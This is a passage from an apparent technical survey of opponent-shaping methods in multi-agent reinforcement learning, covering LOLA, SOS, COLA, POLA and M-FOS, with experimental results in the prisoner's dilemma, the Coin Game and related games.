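Here r₂(t) is agent 2's reward in round *t*. The vector g₁(t) is the sum, over all rounds so far, of the directions in parameter space that make agent 1's chosen actions more probable, and g₂(t) is the same sum for agent 2. If agent 2 tends to earn more when it cooperates and agent 1 reciprocates, the estimate reflects that a more reciprocal agent 1 gives agent 2 more reason to cooperate. The estimate is correct on average but noisy, because it multiplies two random sums. Foerster and colleagues used batches of 4,000 games for each update and kept the policies fixed within each game. OpenAI acknowledged that the method needed a lot of memory and computation.

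Deep-learning software made the problem worse, because it usually obtains a policy gradient by differentiating a stand-in formula that treats the sampled rewards as fixed numbers. The first derivative is correct, but differentiating again loses terms, because the rewards also depend on the policy. *DiCE* (Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues, 2018) gives a simple example in which the true second derivative is −4 and the usual method returns −2. Its solution is to multiply each reward by exp(τ − τ′), where τ is the summed log-probability of all the actions that could have influenced the reward, and τ′ is a copy that the software treats as a constant. This factor always equals 1, so it leaves the estimated reward unchanged, but its derivatives restore the missing terms, however many times the program differentiates.

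An agent using LOLA with DiCE makes a copy of its co-player's policy, simulates a batch of games, and lets the copy take a learning step. After one or more such steps, it simulates a final batch and differentiates its own reward through all the steps. This method needs no Taylor expansion, and the agent can look ahead as many steps as computing power allows. In the prisoner's dilemma, these agents reached high joint rewards with batches of 64 games, a size at which the original LOLA did not learn stably. *Loaded DiCE* (2019) later allowed DiCE's estimator to use learned predictions of future rewards, so users could trade some bias for less noise.

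All these versions read the co-player's policy parameters directly, which a real competitor would rarely allow. Foerster and colleagues therefore tested a version that estimates the co-player's policy from its behaviour. The agent finds the parameters that make the co-player's observed actions most probable, updates them as it sees new actions, and uses them in place of θ₂. The agent still has to know the co-player's rewards and assume how the co-player learns.

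This substitution has a more basic problem than estimation error. Two neural networks can behave identically with different weights, for example if one has the same units in a different order. An agent therefore can't tell from its co-player's actions which weights the co-player has. LOLA's forecast depends on those weights, because the same learning step can change the two networks' behaviour differently. Zhao and colleagues demonstrated this with networks that had the same architecture and initial policy but different weights, and whose policies were very different after one LOLA update. LOLA is therefore not fully defined when the agent must guess the co-player's parameters, even if it predicts the co-player's current behaviour perfectly.

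### What pairs of LOLA agents learned

Foerster and colleagues ran 50 training runs of the repeated prisoner's dilemma for each kind of pair, with these results at the end of training:

| Both agents use | Tit-for-tat | Average reward per round | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive learning, exact gradients | 20.8% | −1.98 | 0.14 |
| LOLA, exact gradients | 81.0% | −1.06 | 0.19 |
| Naive learning, sampled gradients | 20.0% | −1.98 | 0.00 |
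| LOLA, sampled gradients | 66.4% | −1.17 | 0.34 |

The rewards are easier to interpret than the percentages. If a fifth of the naive pairs had cooperated throughout, their average reward would have been higher, at about −1.8, so the 20.8% seems to include policies that resembled tit-for-tat in some respects but still led to defection. LOLA's average of −1.06 is close to the −1 that full cooperation earns. Its agents usually opened with cooperation, continued after mutual cooperation, and stopped when the other defected.

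Other researchers have reproduced the result with exact gradients. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) obtained −1.04 for LOLA and −1.98 for naive learning. Zhao and colleagues also found that LOLA reliably learned tit-for-tat when each policy was a table of probabilities. When they replaced the table with a neural network in the same game, LOLA often learned to defect.

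In matching pennies, LOLA agents had nothing to gain from cooperating. One player wins if both pennies show the same side, the other wins if they differ, and the only equilibrium is for both to choose at random with equal probability. Exact LOLA pairs reached it in 98.8% of runs and naive pairs in none. Foerster and colleagues suggested that a LOLA agent anticipates that exploiting its co-player's current bias will give it a new bias of its own, which will be exploitable after the co-player's next step. So LOLA has no general tendency to be nice, and it produced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma because a co-player's cooperation is valuable there and reciprocity is a way to get it.

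LOLA also earned the highest average reward in a round-robin tournament of the prisoner's dilemma against four older kinds of learner, including one that learns the value of each action and one that changes its learning speed depending on whether it is winning. In matching pennies, LOLA finished near the middle.

The Coin Game was a harder test because the agents had to learn from a picture of the grid, using neural networks with memory. Over ten training runs, naive learners picked up coins regardless of colour. About 80% of the coins LOLA agents collected were their own colour, but this fell to about 60% when the agents had to estimate each other's policies. Half would match by chance, so the agents that used estimates cooperated only a little. OpenAI also reported that their training could be unstable.

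Later work makes even the 80% figure doubtful. Zhao and colleagues found bugs in the original Coin Game code and warned against comparing results from that code directly with theirs. In their version, agents using LOLA with DiCE soon learned to defect. Lu and colleagues left the method out of their Coin Game experiments because earlier researchers had found that it achieved little even in a simplified version with a fully cooperative reward. The evidence that LOLA leads to cooperation is therefore strong for small games in which the agents know each other's policies, and much weaker for larger ones.

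Agents that estimate their co-player's policy have done better in small games. Lee and colleagues entered such a version of LOLA in a nine-method prisoner's dilemma tournament, with payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, and it came second. Against a naive learner, LOLA averaged 2.90 points and the learner 2.60, so both did well, LOLA slightly more so. In self-play, its score was 43% of the way from the lowest entrant's to the highest. Against four of the five methods trained over a co-player's whole course of learning, both sides averaged less than 2 points. Against the fifth, a learning rule that Lee and colleagues introduced, LOLA averaged 2.76 and its co-player 2.58.

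### Whether self-interest leads both sides to LOLA

LOLA pairs cooperate, but a selfish designer would also want to know whether LOLA is the best rule to choose. Foerster and colleagues examined this by matching different learning rules in the prisoner's dilemma, with exact gradients. They included second-order LOLA, whose agent assumes that its co-player uses ordinary LOLA and differentiates through that rule instead of the naive one. Each entry is the reward of the agent named on the left:

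| Agent's learning rule | Against a naive learner | Against LOLA | Against second-order LOLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | −1.99 | −1.54 | −1.46 |
| LOLA | −1.28 | −1.04 | −1.14 |
| Second-order LOLA | −1.46 | −1.17 | not reported |

If both agents are naive learners, either can raise its reward from −1.99 to −1.28 by switching to LOLA. The naive co-player's reward also rises, to −1.54, but the LOLA agent gets about 61% of the combined gain over mutual defection. This is a milder version of what an extortioner does to an adapting player. The naive learner then has a reason to switch too, because that would raise its reward from −1.54 to −1.04. LOLA earns more than naive learning whichever of these rules the co-player uses, so an agent can prefer LOLA without knowing its co-player's rule.

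There was no sign that a LOLA agent would gain by looking further ahead when playing another LOLA agent. Second-order LOLA correctly assumes that such a co-player uses LOLA, but it earned −1.17 where ordinary LOLA earned −1.04, and it lowered the co-player's reward to −1.14. The difference of 0.13 is smaller than the variation between LOLA runs in the main experiment, so it is weak evidence that looking further ahead does harm. Second-order LOLA also did worse than ordinary LOLA against naive learners, about whom its assumption is wrong.

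A pair of learning rules, like a pair of policies, is in equilibrium if neither agent can do better by changing its own. Foerster and colleagues took their results as a sign that two LOLA agents form a stable equilibrium among rules that make small, gradient-based changes. On this view, self-interest leads both players to adopt LOLA, LOLA leads them to reciprocate, and there is no arms race towards ever deeper forecasts. This is the early work's most direct argument that strategic sophistication can produce cooperation by itself.

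Foerster and colleagues didn't claim to have proved that LOLA can't be exploited. They compared only three rules in one small game, and only second-order LOLA was designed to anticipate LOLA. A rival could also search widely for a policy that exploits a LOLA learner, instead of following a local gradient. The researchers expected this to work unless LOLA was itself an equilibrium, and they left the test to later work. In 2022, Lu and colleagues reported the first learning algorithm that exploits LOLA.

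The agents in this comparison also knew their co-player's exact policy and could calculate exactly how each player's reward depended on both policies. This knowledge didn't give them a motive to cooperate, and naive learners with exact gradients still defected. But it let LOLA calculate its shaping term more accurately, and the weaker Coin Game results with estimated policies suggest that accuracy mattered. Foerster and colleagues did not repeat the comparison of learning rules for agents that had to infer each other's policies.

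Two LOLA agents also misjudge each other, because each assumes that the other is naive. *COLA* (2022) calls this "arrogant", since each agent expects to shape its co-player without adapting in turn. It links this arrogance to LOLA's failure to stay at some points where both players' own gradients are zero. The 2017 experiments therefore left open whether the agents cooperated because they looked ahead or because each underestimated the other.

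## 2018–2022: testing whether LOLA's cooperation survives correction of its assumptions

If LOLA agents cooperate only because each wrongly predicts that the other will learn naively, agents that understood each other better would go back to defecting. Between 2018 and 2022, researchers corrected this false prediction and two related faults: LOLA agents can push each other away from good outcomes, and what they learn depends on how their policies are parameterized.

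### Two cyclists facing opposite ways

In *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, Letcher and colleagues began by defining the points where learning ought to stop. They worked with losses, which are rewards with the sign reversed, so lower is better. A fixed point is a pair of policies at which each agent's own gradient is zero, so two naive learners would stay there. To define stability, they put both agents' gradients into one vector and used H, the matrix of its derivatives with respect to all the parameters. A fixed point is stable if dᵀHd is at least zero for every displacement d. This means that if a small change moves the agents away from the point, their next gradient steps don't, on balance, carry them further away.

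Nash equilibrium would be too weak a standard here. Suppose one agent controls *x*, another controls *y*, and both have the loss *xy*. At *x* = *y* = 0, neither can lower its loss alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. But if one agent raises *x* while the other lowers *y*, both losses fall without limit. This point is unstable, and a good learning method should leave it.

LOLA's update has two parts. The look-ahead part consists of the naive gradient and the term that Foerster and colleagues left out. Used alone, it gives Zhang and Lesser's 2010 agent, which takes the co-player's predicted learning step as given. The shaping part measures what the agent can gain by changing that step. At a fixed point the predicted step is zero, so the look-ahead part vanishes. The shaping part usually does not, because the agent can still change its own policy to move the co-player in a direction that benefits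 the agent. LOLA agents can therefore move away from a stable fixed point, even one that is a Nash equilibrium.

Letcher and colleagues built a small game in which this hurts both agents. Two cyclists sit on a tandem facing opposite ways and pedal with forces *x* and *y*. To move together they need *x* + *y* to be near zero, but each finds it easier to pedal forwards. Their losses are

L₁ = (x + y)² − 2x

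L₂ = (x + y)² − 2y

The gradient of each cyclist's loss with respect to their own action is 2(*x* + *y*) − 2, so every point with *x* + *y* = 1 is a stable fixed point. The two cyclists' losses average zero at these points.

Now both cyclists use LOLA with step size η, and each assumes the other's step size is also η. Starting from *x* + *y* = 1, cyclist 1 calculates that pushing one unit harder would make cyclist 2's next naive step smaller by 2η. Each unit that cyclist 2 holds back reduces cyclist 1's loss by 2, so pushing one unit harder seems to reduce it by 4η. Cyclist 2 makes the same calculation, and both push harder. They stop only when *x* + *y* reaches (1 − 2η)/(1 − 4η). At η = 0.1 this is 4/3, and the average loss is 4/9. Either cyclist would now do better by easing off alone, but each expects the other to respond by pushing harder. Letcher and colleagues called this behaviour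 "arrogant".

Their remedy, Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS), multiplies the shaping part by a weight *p* between 0 and 1, which the program recalculates at every step. One rule limits *p* when the shaping part opposes the look-ahead part, so that shaping cancels at most half of the progress in the look-ahead direction under the setting used in the experiments. The other rule applies near a fixed point, where the combined gradient is small, and caps *p* at the square of the gradient's length. In the tandem game at *x* + *y* = 1.01, this makes *p* equal to 0.0008, which almost eliminates shaping. Over 300 runs of the game with η = 0.1, SOS agents always reached *x* + *y* = 1 and averaged a loss of 0, while LOLA agents averaged 4/9.

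Letcher and colleagues proved that with small enough steps, SOS can converge only to fixed points. If H is invertible at a stable fixed point, SOS converges to that point from any start close enough to it. It almost never converges to points that are unstable in some direction. These guarantees cover every game with smooth enough losses, but they apply equally to cooperative and uncooperative fixed points.

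In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, SOS agents mostly learned tit-for-tat. Their policies and losses were almost the same as those of LOLA agents, with losses close to 1 per round. Agents that used only the look-ahead part of the update mostly defected, as did naive learners and agents using two methods designed purely to stabilise learning. Predicting the co-player's next step was therefore not enough for cooperation; agents also had to take account of their influence on that step. SOS could shrink this shaping part of the update to nothing near a fixed point without losing cooperation. But each SOS agent still wrongly treats the other as a naive learner, and far from a fixed point it often applies the shaping part at full strength.

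### Agents that predict each other correctly

The obvious correction is second-order LOLA, which assumes that the co-player uses ordinary LOLA. But if both agents use second-order LOLA, this assumption is wrong too, and the same problem recurs at every higher order. If the predictions converge as the order rises, each agent predicts the other correctly in the limit. In *COLA*, Willi and colleagues showed that they need not converge. In the tandem game with η = 1 and *x* + *y* = 1, a naive learner takes a step of 0, a first-order LOLA agent a step of 4, a second-order agent 12 and a third-order agent 28. Each additional level also requires higher-order derivatives.

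COLA, short for Consistent LOLA, avoids the regress by looking directly for two update rules that fit together. Write f₁ and f₂ for the steps the agents take from any pair of policies. In terms of rewards, the rules are consistent if

f₁(θ₁, θ₂) = η ∇₁ V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + f₂(θ₁, θ₂))

f₂(θ₁, θ₂) = η ∇₂ V₂(θ₁ + f₁(θ₁, θ₂), θ₂)

Each agent's step is then the best small change given the other's actual step, including how the other's step depends on the agent's own policy. Willi and colleagues represented f₁ and f₂ with small neural networks. They drew random pairs of policies, measured the gap between the two sides of each equation, and trained the networks to reduce it. They then used the trained networks to train agents in the game. The calculation solves for both rules together and requires both agents' rewards and parameters.

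Willi and colleagues proved that consistency does not remove LOLA's arrogance, which researchers had suspected came from its false prediction. They found a consistent pair of rules for the tandem game that preserves none of the stable fixed points, and showed that no consistent pair of linear rules preserves more than one. At η = 0.1, correcting the prediction removes about half of LOLA's overshoot, and consistent cyclists stop at *x* + *y* = 1.17. The rest of the overshoot comes from shaping itself. Each cyclist correctly predicts that the other will give way a little, so both push harder.

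| Cyclists' method (η = 0.1) | Final *x* + *y* | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| LOLA | 1.33 | 0.44 |
| Consistent rules | 1.17 | 0.20 |
| SOS | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| SOS, each also counting the other's loss | 0.50 | −0.25 |

The last row comes from a later variant of SOS in *Preference-based opponent shaping in differentiable games* (Qiao, Hu and colleagues, 2024), which adds a weighted copy of the other agent's loss to each agent's own. With a weight of 1, the cyclists reach the lowest total loss the game allows. So the stable fixed points that SOS was built to protect are not necessarily cooperative, and the further gain here came from changing the objective. In the full method, the agents also learn the weights, and each estimates how the other's weight responds to its own. If the product of the two weights reaches 1, both agents are in effect pursuing the same goal.

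Qiao and colleagues also found that LOLA and SOS agents in Stag Hunt tended to settle for 1 point each when an equilibrium worth 4 each was available. In this game, two hunters score highest by hunting stag together, and neither would gain by defecting on a partner who cooperates, but a player who hunts stag alone scores poorly.

In the prisoner's dilemma, what the agents learned depended on the look-ahead rate, the learning rate η that each agent assumes for its co-player. Willi and colleagues set it equal to the agents' own learning rate. At a rate of 0.03, every method they tried, including COLA, ended in mutual defection. At 1.0, LOLA and SOS agents learned tit-for-tat, and COLA agents learned a noisier version of it that earned close to the best possible total.

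The earlier example, in which agent 1 reciprocates with probability *r* and agent 2 cooperates with probability *q*, shows why the rate η matters. When both probabilities are one half, LOLA's gradient on *r* is −0.5 + 3η, so agent 1 becomes more reciprocal only if η exceeds one sixth. At η = 0.03 the gradient is −0.41, so agent 1 learns to defect even though it correctly computes the direction of its influence on agent 2. The full game has a different threshold because its policies have more parameters and the program stores them differently.

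COLA's result suggests that LOLA agents don't need to mistake each other for naive learners to cooperate. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because the networks solved the consistency equations only roughly in this game. At a look-ahead rate of 1.0, the remaining gap averaged 1.06, whereas in the tandem game it was practically zero. Fourth-order LOLA's gap was still far larger, at 381. At that rate, adding levels of reasoning made the agents' predictions of each other worse, and higher-order LOLA failed to converge.

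Deeper reasoning also failed to produce cooperation when agents ignored their influence on each other's learning. In 2019 Schäfer and Anandkumar proposed competitive gradient descent and said it was equivalent to carrying LOLA's regress to its limit. Willi and colleagues proved that it is the limit of only the look-ahead part of LOLA. Its agents anticipate each other's anticipations without end, but none considers how changing its own policy would alter the other's learning step. They defected even at the high look-ahead rate.

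Correct prediction made more difference in an ultimatum game in which player 1 could offer to split 10 dollars equally or to keep 8. At low look-ahead rates, all the methods settled on the unequal split, but at a high rate, only COLA consistently reached the equal one. As with extortion, player 2 has a selfish reason to refuse 2 dollars now if it expects the refusal to change player 1's future offers.

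COLA also converged at look-ahead rates where LOLA and SOS did not, most clearly in two games of pure conflict. In matching pennies at a rate of 10, COLA converged but LOLA and SOS mostly failed to. In a simpler game with losses *xy* and −*xy*, Willi and colleagues proved that LOLA and SOS diverge at any rate above 1, while consistent linear rules converge at every rate. Players in these two games cannot gain by cooperating, so the results concern only stability. In Chicken, the original LOLA update and SOS led both drivers to crash, which COLA avoided.

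### The same policy in different parameters

The way a program stores a policy can determine whether LOLA leads to reciprocity. In the earlier example with *r* and *q*, setting η = 0.1 makes the gradient on *r* −0.5 + 0.3 = −0.2, so agent 1 becomes less reciprocal. Now suppose that agent 2's program stores a number φ and cooperates with probability *q* = 2φ. Its behaviour is unchanged, but one unit of φ moves *q* by two units. This doubles both agent 1's gain per unit of φ and agent 2's gradient with respect to φ. The shaping term is the product of the two, so it quadruples, and the gradient on *r* becomes −0.5 + 1.2 = +0.7. Agent 1 now learns to reciprocate, even though the payoffs, policies and nominal step size are the same.

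A memory-one policy normally has a separate parameter for each of its five probabilities. Zhao and colleagues tested a more elaborate change, mixing the parameters so that raising one of them made the agent more willing to cooperate after it alone had cooperated, and less willing in the other four situations. The agents could still express any policy, but LOLA no longer found tit-for-tat. The table below gives the average probabilities of cooperating that agents learned in 20 runs with the usual payoffs, including agents whose policies were neural networks. POLA (proximal LOLA) is the correction that Zhao and colleagues proposed.

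| Method and form of policy | First round | Both cooperated | Only the co-player cooperated | Only the agent cooperated | Both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOLA, separate parameters | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| LOLA, mixed parameters | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| LOLA, neural network | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| POLA, separate parameters | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
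| POLA, mixed parameters | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| POLA, neural network | 0.68 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.02 |

When LOLA agents used neural networks, how often they kept cooperating after mutual cooperation depended on the ratio between what the co-player gained from cooperation and what the agent gave up. At a ratio of 1.67, they kept cooperating only 6% of the time. This rose to 41% at the usual ratio of 2, 88% at 2.33 and 97% at 4. With separate parameters instead of neural networks, the figure was 100% even at a ratio of 1.22.

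POLA removes the dependence by measuring how far an update changes an agent's behaviour instead of how far it changes the stored numbers. Agent 1 chooses the new policy π that maximises

V₁(π, π₂′(π)) − β · D(π₁, π)

Here D measures how much the agent's action probabilities differ between the old policy π₁ and the new one, and β sets the penalty for changing them. The term π₂′(π) is agent 2's predicted response. Agent 1 assumes that agent 2 also maximises its own reward, against π, minus a penalty for changing its behaviour. The calculation depends only on what the agents do, so two programs with the same behaviour produce the same update, as long as the best choice is unique. LOLA is the special case in which linear approximations replace the rewards and distance between parameters replaces D.

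Solving this problem exactly is usually impractical, so Zhao and colleagues approximated it with many small gradient steps. The result therefore still depends somewhat on the parameters, as the table shows. POLA agents with neural networks usually returned cooperation, but they also cooperated 45% of the time after the co-player had exploited them. Against an agent with exactly these average probabilities, a co-player that defected once during mutual cooperation would gain 1 immediately and lose about 1.04 in the next round, which is only just enough to discourage defection.

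In a harder version of the prisoner's dilemma, the networks could use the whole history of play and the agents had to estimate their gradients from simulated games. LOLA agents often learned to defect every time. POLA agents almost always cooperated with each other and usually defected against a program that always defects. But each POLA update required 1.2 million games, because it took 200 steps and each step used three batches of 2,000 games.

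POLA agents also did well in a three-by-three Coin Game. They earned close to the cooperative maximum of one third of a point per move, and they lost almost nothing against a program that grabbed every coin. They performed almost as well when they had to model the co-player from its actions, although cooperation in the Coin Game fell slightly. Even then, they knew the rules well enough to simulate the game.

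In principle, POLA can use any form of model for its co-player. Zhao and colleagues tested this in the memory-one game by changing only the model, not the agents' own policies. When the model had mixed parameters, LOLA agents learned to defect, while POLA agents still learned to reciprocate. But LOLA worked well with a neural-network model. The researchers' explanation was that a naive co-player's next step is usually towards defection regardless of how the co-player is represented, whereas the agent's own step towards reciprocity is more sensitive to representation.

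The belief-based method of Sane and colleagues avoids this problem by shaping observers' beliefs instead of a co-player's parameters. An observer's belief about the agent's hidden role is a short list of probabilities, and Bayes' rule determines how each of the agent's actions changes it. The agent therefore doesn't need to know the observers' network weights or forecast their learning steps. In Avalon, a game in which spies hide among loyal players, an agent that looked three belief updates ahead won 42% of games, and an ordinary learner won 34%. An agent that modelled each observer separately won up to 56%.

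Looking further ahead did not always help. In a second hidden-role game, the agent won 10% of games without shaping, about 20% with three updates (with wide variation between runs), and 7% with five. Sane and colleagues proved a bound on the error in the agent's gradient. The bound grows with the number of updates because mistakes about what observers see accumulate. They did not test the prisoner's dilemma or compare the method with LOLA. In their games, the agent gains by hiding its role from enemies and revealing it to allies, so getting better at influencing beliefs helps it deceive as well as cooperate.

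### Step sizes and starting policies

The table's perfect score for LOLA with separate parameters is partly due to the agents' starting policies. Zhao and colleagues began every run with agents about equally likely to cooperate or defect. If the look-ahead rate was large enough, LOLA's update always moved these policies towards cooperating when the co-player had just cooperated and defecting when it had not. A large step in that direction takes an agent most of the way to tit-for-tat. The researchers also tried many step sizes and reported those that produced tit-for-tat most often. Naive learners could find tit-for-tat if they started close enough to it, but they never did from these starting policies, so LOLA's advantage was in getting from nearly random play to reciprocity.

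LOLA needs a high look-ahead rate because its forecast is so short. A LOLA agent gives up reward now to reciprocate, and usually counts only the benefit from its co-player's next learning step. If the co-player learns slowly, that benefit looks too small to justify reciprocating, even if the agent's influence would add up over hundreds of steps. Raising η enlarges the one step LOLA counts, which partly makes up for the steps it leaves out. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) lists this short horizon as a limitation of LOLA, SOS and COLA, along with noisy higher-order derivatives and the need to know the co-player's learning rule. Lee and colleagues add that SOS, COLA and POLA all need the co-player's payoffs and parameters, though one version of POLA replaces the parameters with a model fitted to the co-player's actions.

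Reciprocity between LOLA agents in the prisoner's dilemma thus doesn't rest on the false prediction alone. It survived when SOS limited the shaping part and, less certainly, when COLA made the agents' predictions of each other more accurate. It also appeared in neural networks with POLA's correction. In each case the agents had to consider their influence on the co-player's learning, and agents that only predicted that learning defected. But whether this influence made reciprocating seem worthwhile depended on the look-ahead rate and, for LOLA, on how the program stored the policies. The experiments also provide little evidence about exploitation, because in the prisoner's dilemma agents played copies of themselves, and Zhao and colleagues added only a program that always defects. None of the experiments tested whether an agent that planned over a co-player's whole course of learning would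 still choose to cooperate.

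## 2022–2026: agents trained over a co-player's whole course of learning

An agent that plans beyond its co-player's next learning step might find that reciprocity brings more reward than LOLA predicts. It might also find ways to exploit its co-player that bring reward only after many steps. Lu and colleagues tested both possibilities in 2022 with Model-Free Opponent Shaping (M-FOS), which trains an agent to maximise its total reward over its co-player's whole course of learning. Naive learners earned less against M-FOS agents than they would have from mutual defection. M-FOS agents cooperated with each other after a training schedule that began with naive partners.

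### A game in which each move is a policy

M-FOS defines a meta-game in which each step is a whole episode of the original game. The co-player learns after each step.

| Part of the meta-game | In the repeated prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|
| State | The policies both players used in the last episode, ten probabilities in all |
| Action | The agent's policy for the next episode, five probabilities |
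| Reward | The agent's discounted reward from that episode |
| Length | 100 episodes |

The agent needs a rule for choosing its next policy from the current state. Call this meta-policy M, and let f be the co-player's learning rule. Training looks for the M that maximises the expected value of

Σₜ V₁(θ₁(t), θ₂(t))

where θ₁(t+1) is a random draw from M(θ₁(t), θ₂(t)) and θ₂(t+1) = f(θ₁(t), θ₂(t)).

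M-FOS observes only how the co-player's policy changes, not f itself. In the prisoner's dilemma, M is a small neural network, and each run of 100 episodes starts with random policies for both players. Lu and colleagues trained the network with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard policy-gradient method, and separately with a genetic algorithm, which makes many randomly altered copies of the network and produces the next generation from the best scorer. Neither method differentiates through the co-player's learning or requires the co-player's payoffs.

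M-FOS still has two advantages that a real competitor might lack. In matrix games it reads the co-player's policy directly, and it can practise against a very large number of new co-players. When Lee and colleagues reproduced the method in 2026, training took about 4.2 million runs of 100 episodes.

The longer horizon changes which sacrifices are worth making. Suppose an agent gives up 1 point per round for ten episodes to teach its co-player to cooperate. LOLA compares this loss with the gain from one learning step. Over 100 episodes, ignoring discounting, the agent recovers the loss if its reward rises by about 0.11 points per round in the other 90. But the same calculation can make it worthwhile to build up a co-player's cooperation in order to exploit it later.

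### Exploiting learners, including LOLA

Lu and colleagues matched M-FOS with a naive learner, with LOLA and with M-MAML, a method that plans only its starting policy over the co-player's whole course of learning and then learns naively. Each column gives one method's average reward against the co-players on the left:

| Co-player | M-FOS's reward | Naive learner's reward | LOLA's reward | M-MAML's reward |
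|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-FOS | −1.01 | −2.14 | −2.09 | −1.86 |
| Naive learner | −0.51 | −1.98 | −1.30 | −1.25 |
| LOLA | −0.73 | −1.52 | −1.09 | −1.15 |
| M-MAML | −0.67 | −1.28 | −1.04 | −1.17 |

Against M-FOS, the naive learner averaged −2.14. It could have guaranteed itself at least −2 by always defecting, so no fixed policy, even an extortionate one, could have held it below −2 once it had found its best reply. M-FOS kept it below −2 by changing policy between episodes. It played tit-for-tat until the learner was mostly cooperating, then alternated between an extortion-like policy and plain defection. A naive learner changes its policy only slightly in response to the one it has just faced, so it was still cooperating often when M-FOS defected. M-FOS then returned to a policy that rewarded cooperation before the learner had learned to stop cooperating.

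To remove this delay, Lu and colleagues tried a co-player that saw M-FOS's next policy and took a thousand gradient steps towards the best reply before playing. M-FOS still averaged −0.71. It now settled on policies that made the relationship between the two players' payoffs nearly linear and favourable to itself, much like Press and Dyson's extortionate strategies. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the researchers had not expected M-FOS to find such strategies.

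Playing with LOLA raised the naive learner's reward from −1.98 to −1.52, while playing with M-FOS lowered it to −2.14. Looking further ahead slightly raised the two players' combined reward, from −2.82 with LOLA to −2.65 with M-FOS, but M-FOS's own reward exceeded LOLA's by more than that increase.

M-FOS also exploited LOLA, averaging −0.73 while LOLA averaged −2.09. In 2017, Foerster and colleagues had found no advantage in looking one level deeper than LOLA, and had suggested that two LOLA agents might be in equilibrium. M-FOS shows that an agent can gain a lot by looking further ahead in time. But it exploited LOLA only when trained with the genetic algorithm. When trained with PPO, M-FOS failed to find this more profitable strategy, and the two agents cooperated almost fully, with M-FOS averaging −1.03 and LOLA −1.02. For each co-player, the main results give the score from the better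 of the two optimisers.

In matching pennies, where one player's gain is the other's loss, M-FOS averaged 0.20 per round against a naive learner and 0.19 against LOLA. M-FOS kept the naive learner's policy moving in a cycle and anticipated its changes. LOLA gradually approached the equilibrium and earned only 0.02 from the naive learner.

### Cooperation between M-FOS agents

In the prisoner's dilemma, M-FOS has the highest reward in every row of the table, and two M-FOS agents average −1.01. But the four M-FOS results come from agents trained separately for each kind of co-player, so the agent that exploited naive learners was not the agent that cooperated with another M-FOS agent. This weakens the case for applying to M-FOS the argument that Foerster and colleagues made for LOLA, that self-interested designers would choose it whatever the other side used and their agents would then cooperate.

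The cooperative agents also had a special training schedule. Two M-FOS agents avoid LOLA's regress of assumptions about each other because neither models the other's learning. But each is a naive learner in the meta-game, so the problem of equilibrium selection returns, and the outcome depends heavily on where training starts. Lu and colleagues therefore first paired each agent with a naive learner, then slowly raised the probability of pairing it with another M-FOS agent until training was pure self-play. They took the idea partly from the "tracing procedure" of the economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, in which players begin with a shared guess about how a rational player would behave and then repeatedly adjust to each other.

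Under this schedule the agents mostly arrived at tit-for-tat. Each received only its own reward, but the researchers' choice of partners gave them a starting point for cooperation. Lee and colleagues reproduced the result with payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, and the agents averaged 2.99. In the same study, M-FOS agents trained only against naive learners had one of the lowest self-play scores, slightly below that of naive learners themselves. These agents had never met another shaper during training, so the comparison doesn't show what training through self-play alone would have produced. In related experiments, Meulemans and colleagues found that groups of only shapers stayed in mutual defection.

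M-FOS's results in the Coin Game are less secure. Here the agent could not read its co-player's policy. One network studied the play from the last episode and passed a summary to a second network, which chose the moves. The naive learner used PPO, and the co-players learned over 16 episodes. Each entry is the reward of the method on the left:

| | Against M-FOS | Against a naive learner |
|---|---|---|
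| M-FOS | 20.56 | 44.26 |
| Naive learner | −24.62 | 4.25 |

Against M-FOS, the naive learner increasingly picked up coins of its own colour, as a cooperator would, but it still lost points overall. When Lee and colleagues reproduced the experiment with the original code, the result was even more one-sided, with M-FOS scoring 70.89 and the learner −75.00. The self-play result was harder to reproduce, with only one run in three reaching the target they had set based on the published score.

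Part of the difficulty may come from how M-FOS learns from samples. Lu and colleagues calculated rewards in the prisoner's dilemma exactly rather than estimating them from samples. Meulemans and colleagues showed that M-FOS's update gives too much weight to the current episode relative to later ones. When they used M-FOS with sampled rewards in a group of shapers and naive learners, the whole group ended up defecting.

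### What memory adds

A simpler agent can also plan over a co-player's whole course of learning. In *The Good Shepherd*, Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022) kept the agent's policy fixed while a naive co-player took 50 learning steps. They then added up the agent's reward over those steps, adjusted its policy to increase the total, and repeated this with a new co-player. One version differentiated through all 50 steps, while another needed no access to the co-player and compared 256 slightly altered copies of the policy.

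In 12 two-player matrix games, Balaguer and colleagues compared the agent with fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat and, for the first version, an agent trained with LOLA. It matched the best alternative in 11 games and clearly beat every alternative in the prisoner's dilemma.

The researchers also used the method to divide the proceeds of a common fund. Four participants chose how much to contribute, the fund grew by a factor of 1.6, and the agent decided how to share it. The agent achieved higher total welfare than standard ways of dividing the money, both with simulated learners and in an experiment with 236 groups of people. But in this game the researchers had rewarded the agent for the participants' welfare, so its foresight helped it pursue a goal they had chosen.

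A learner can work out the best reply to a fixed policy. In matching pennies, for example, it can eventually exploit any predictable pattern. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (Khan, Willi and colleagues, 2024) therefore distinguishes two kinds of memory. History is what has happened within the current episode, and an agent needs it to reward or punish particular moves. Context is what has happened across earlier episodes, and it shows how the co-player is learning.

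M-FOS divides the two kinds of memory between two networks. Khan and colleagues put both kinds in one recurrent network, which carries an internal memory from one move to the next. Their agent, SHAPER, keeps this memory when an episode ends and clears it only when it meets a new co-player. It receives no information about the co-player's policy or learning rule. Khan and colleagues trained it with evolution strategies, which try many small random changes to the network and move it towards the ones that score well.

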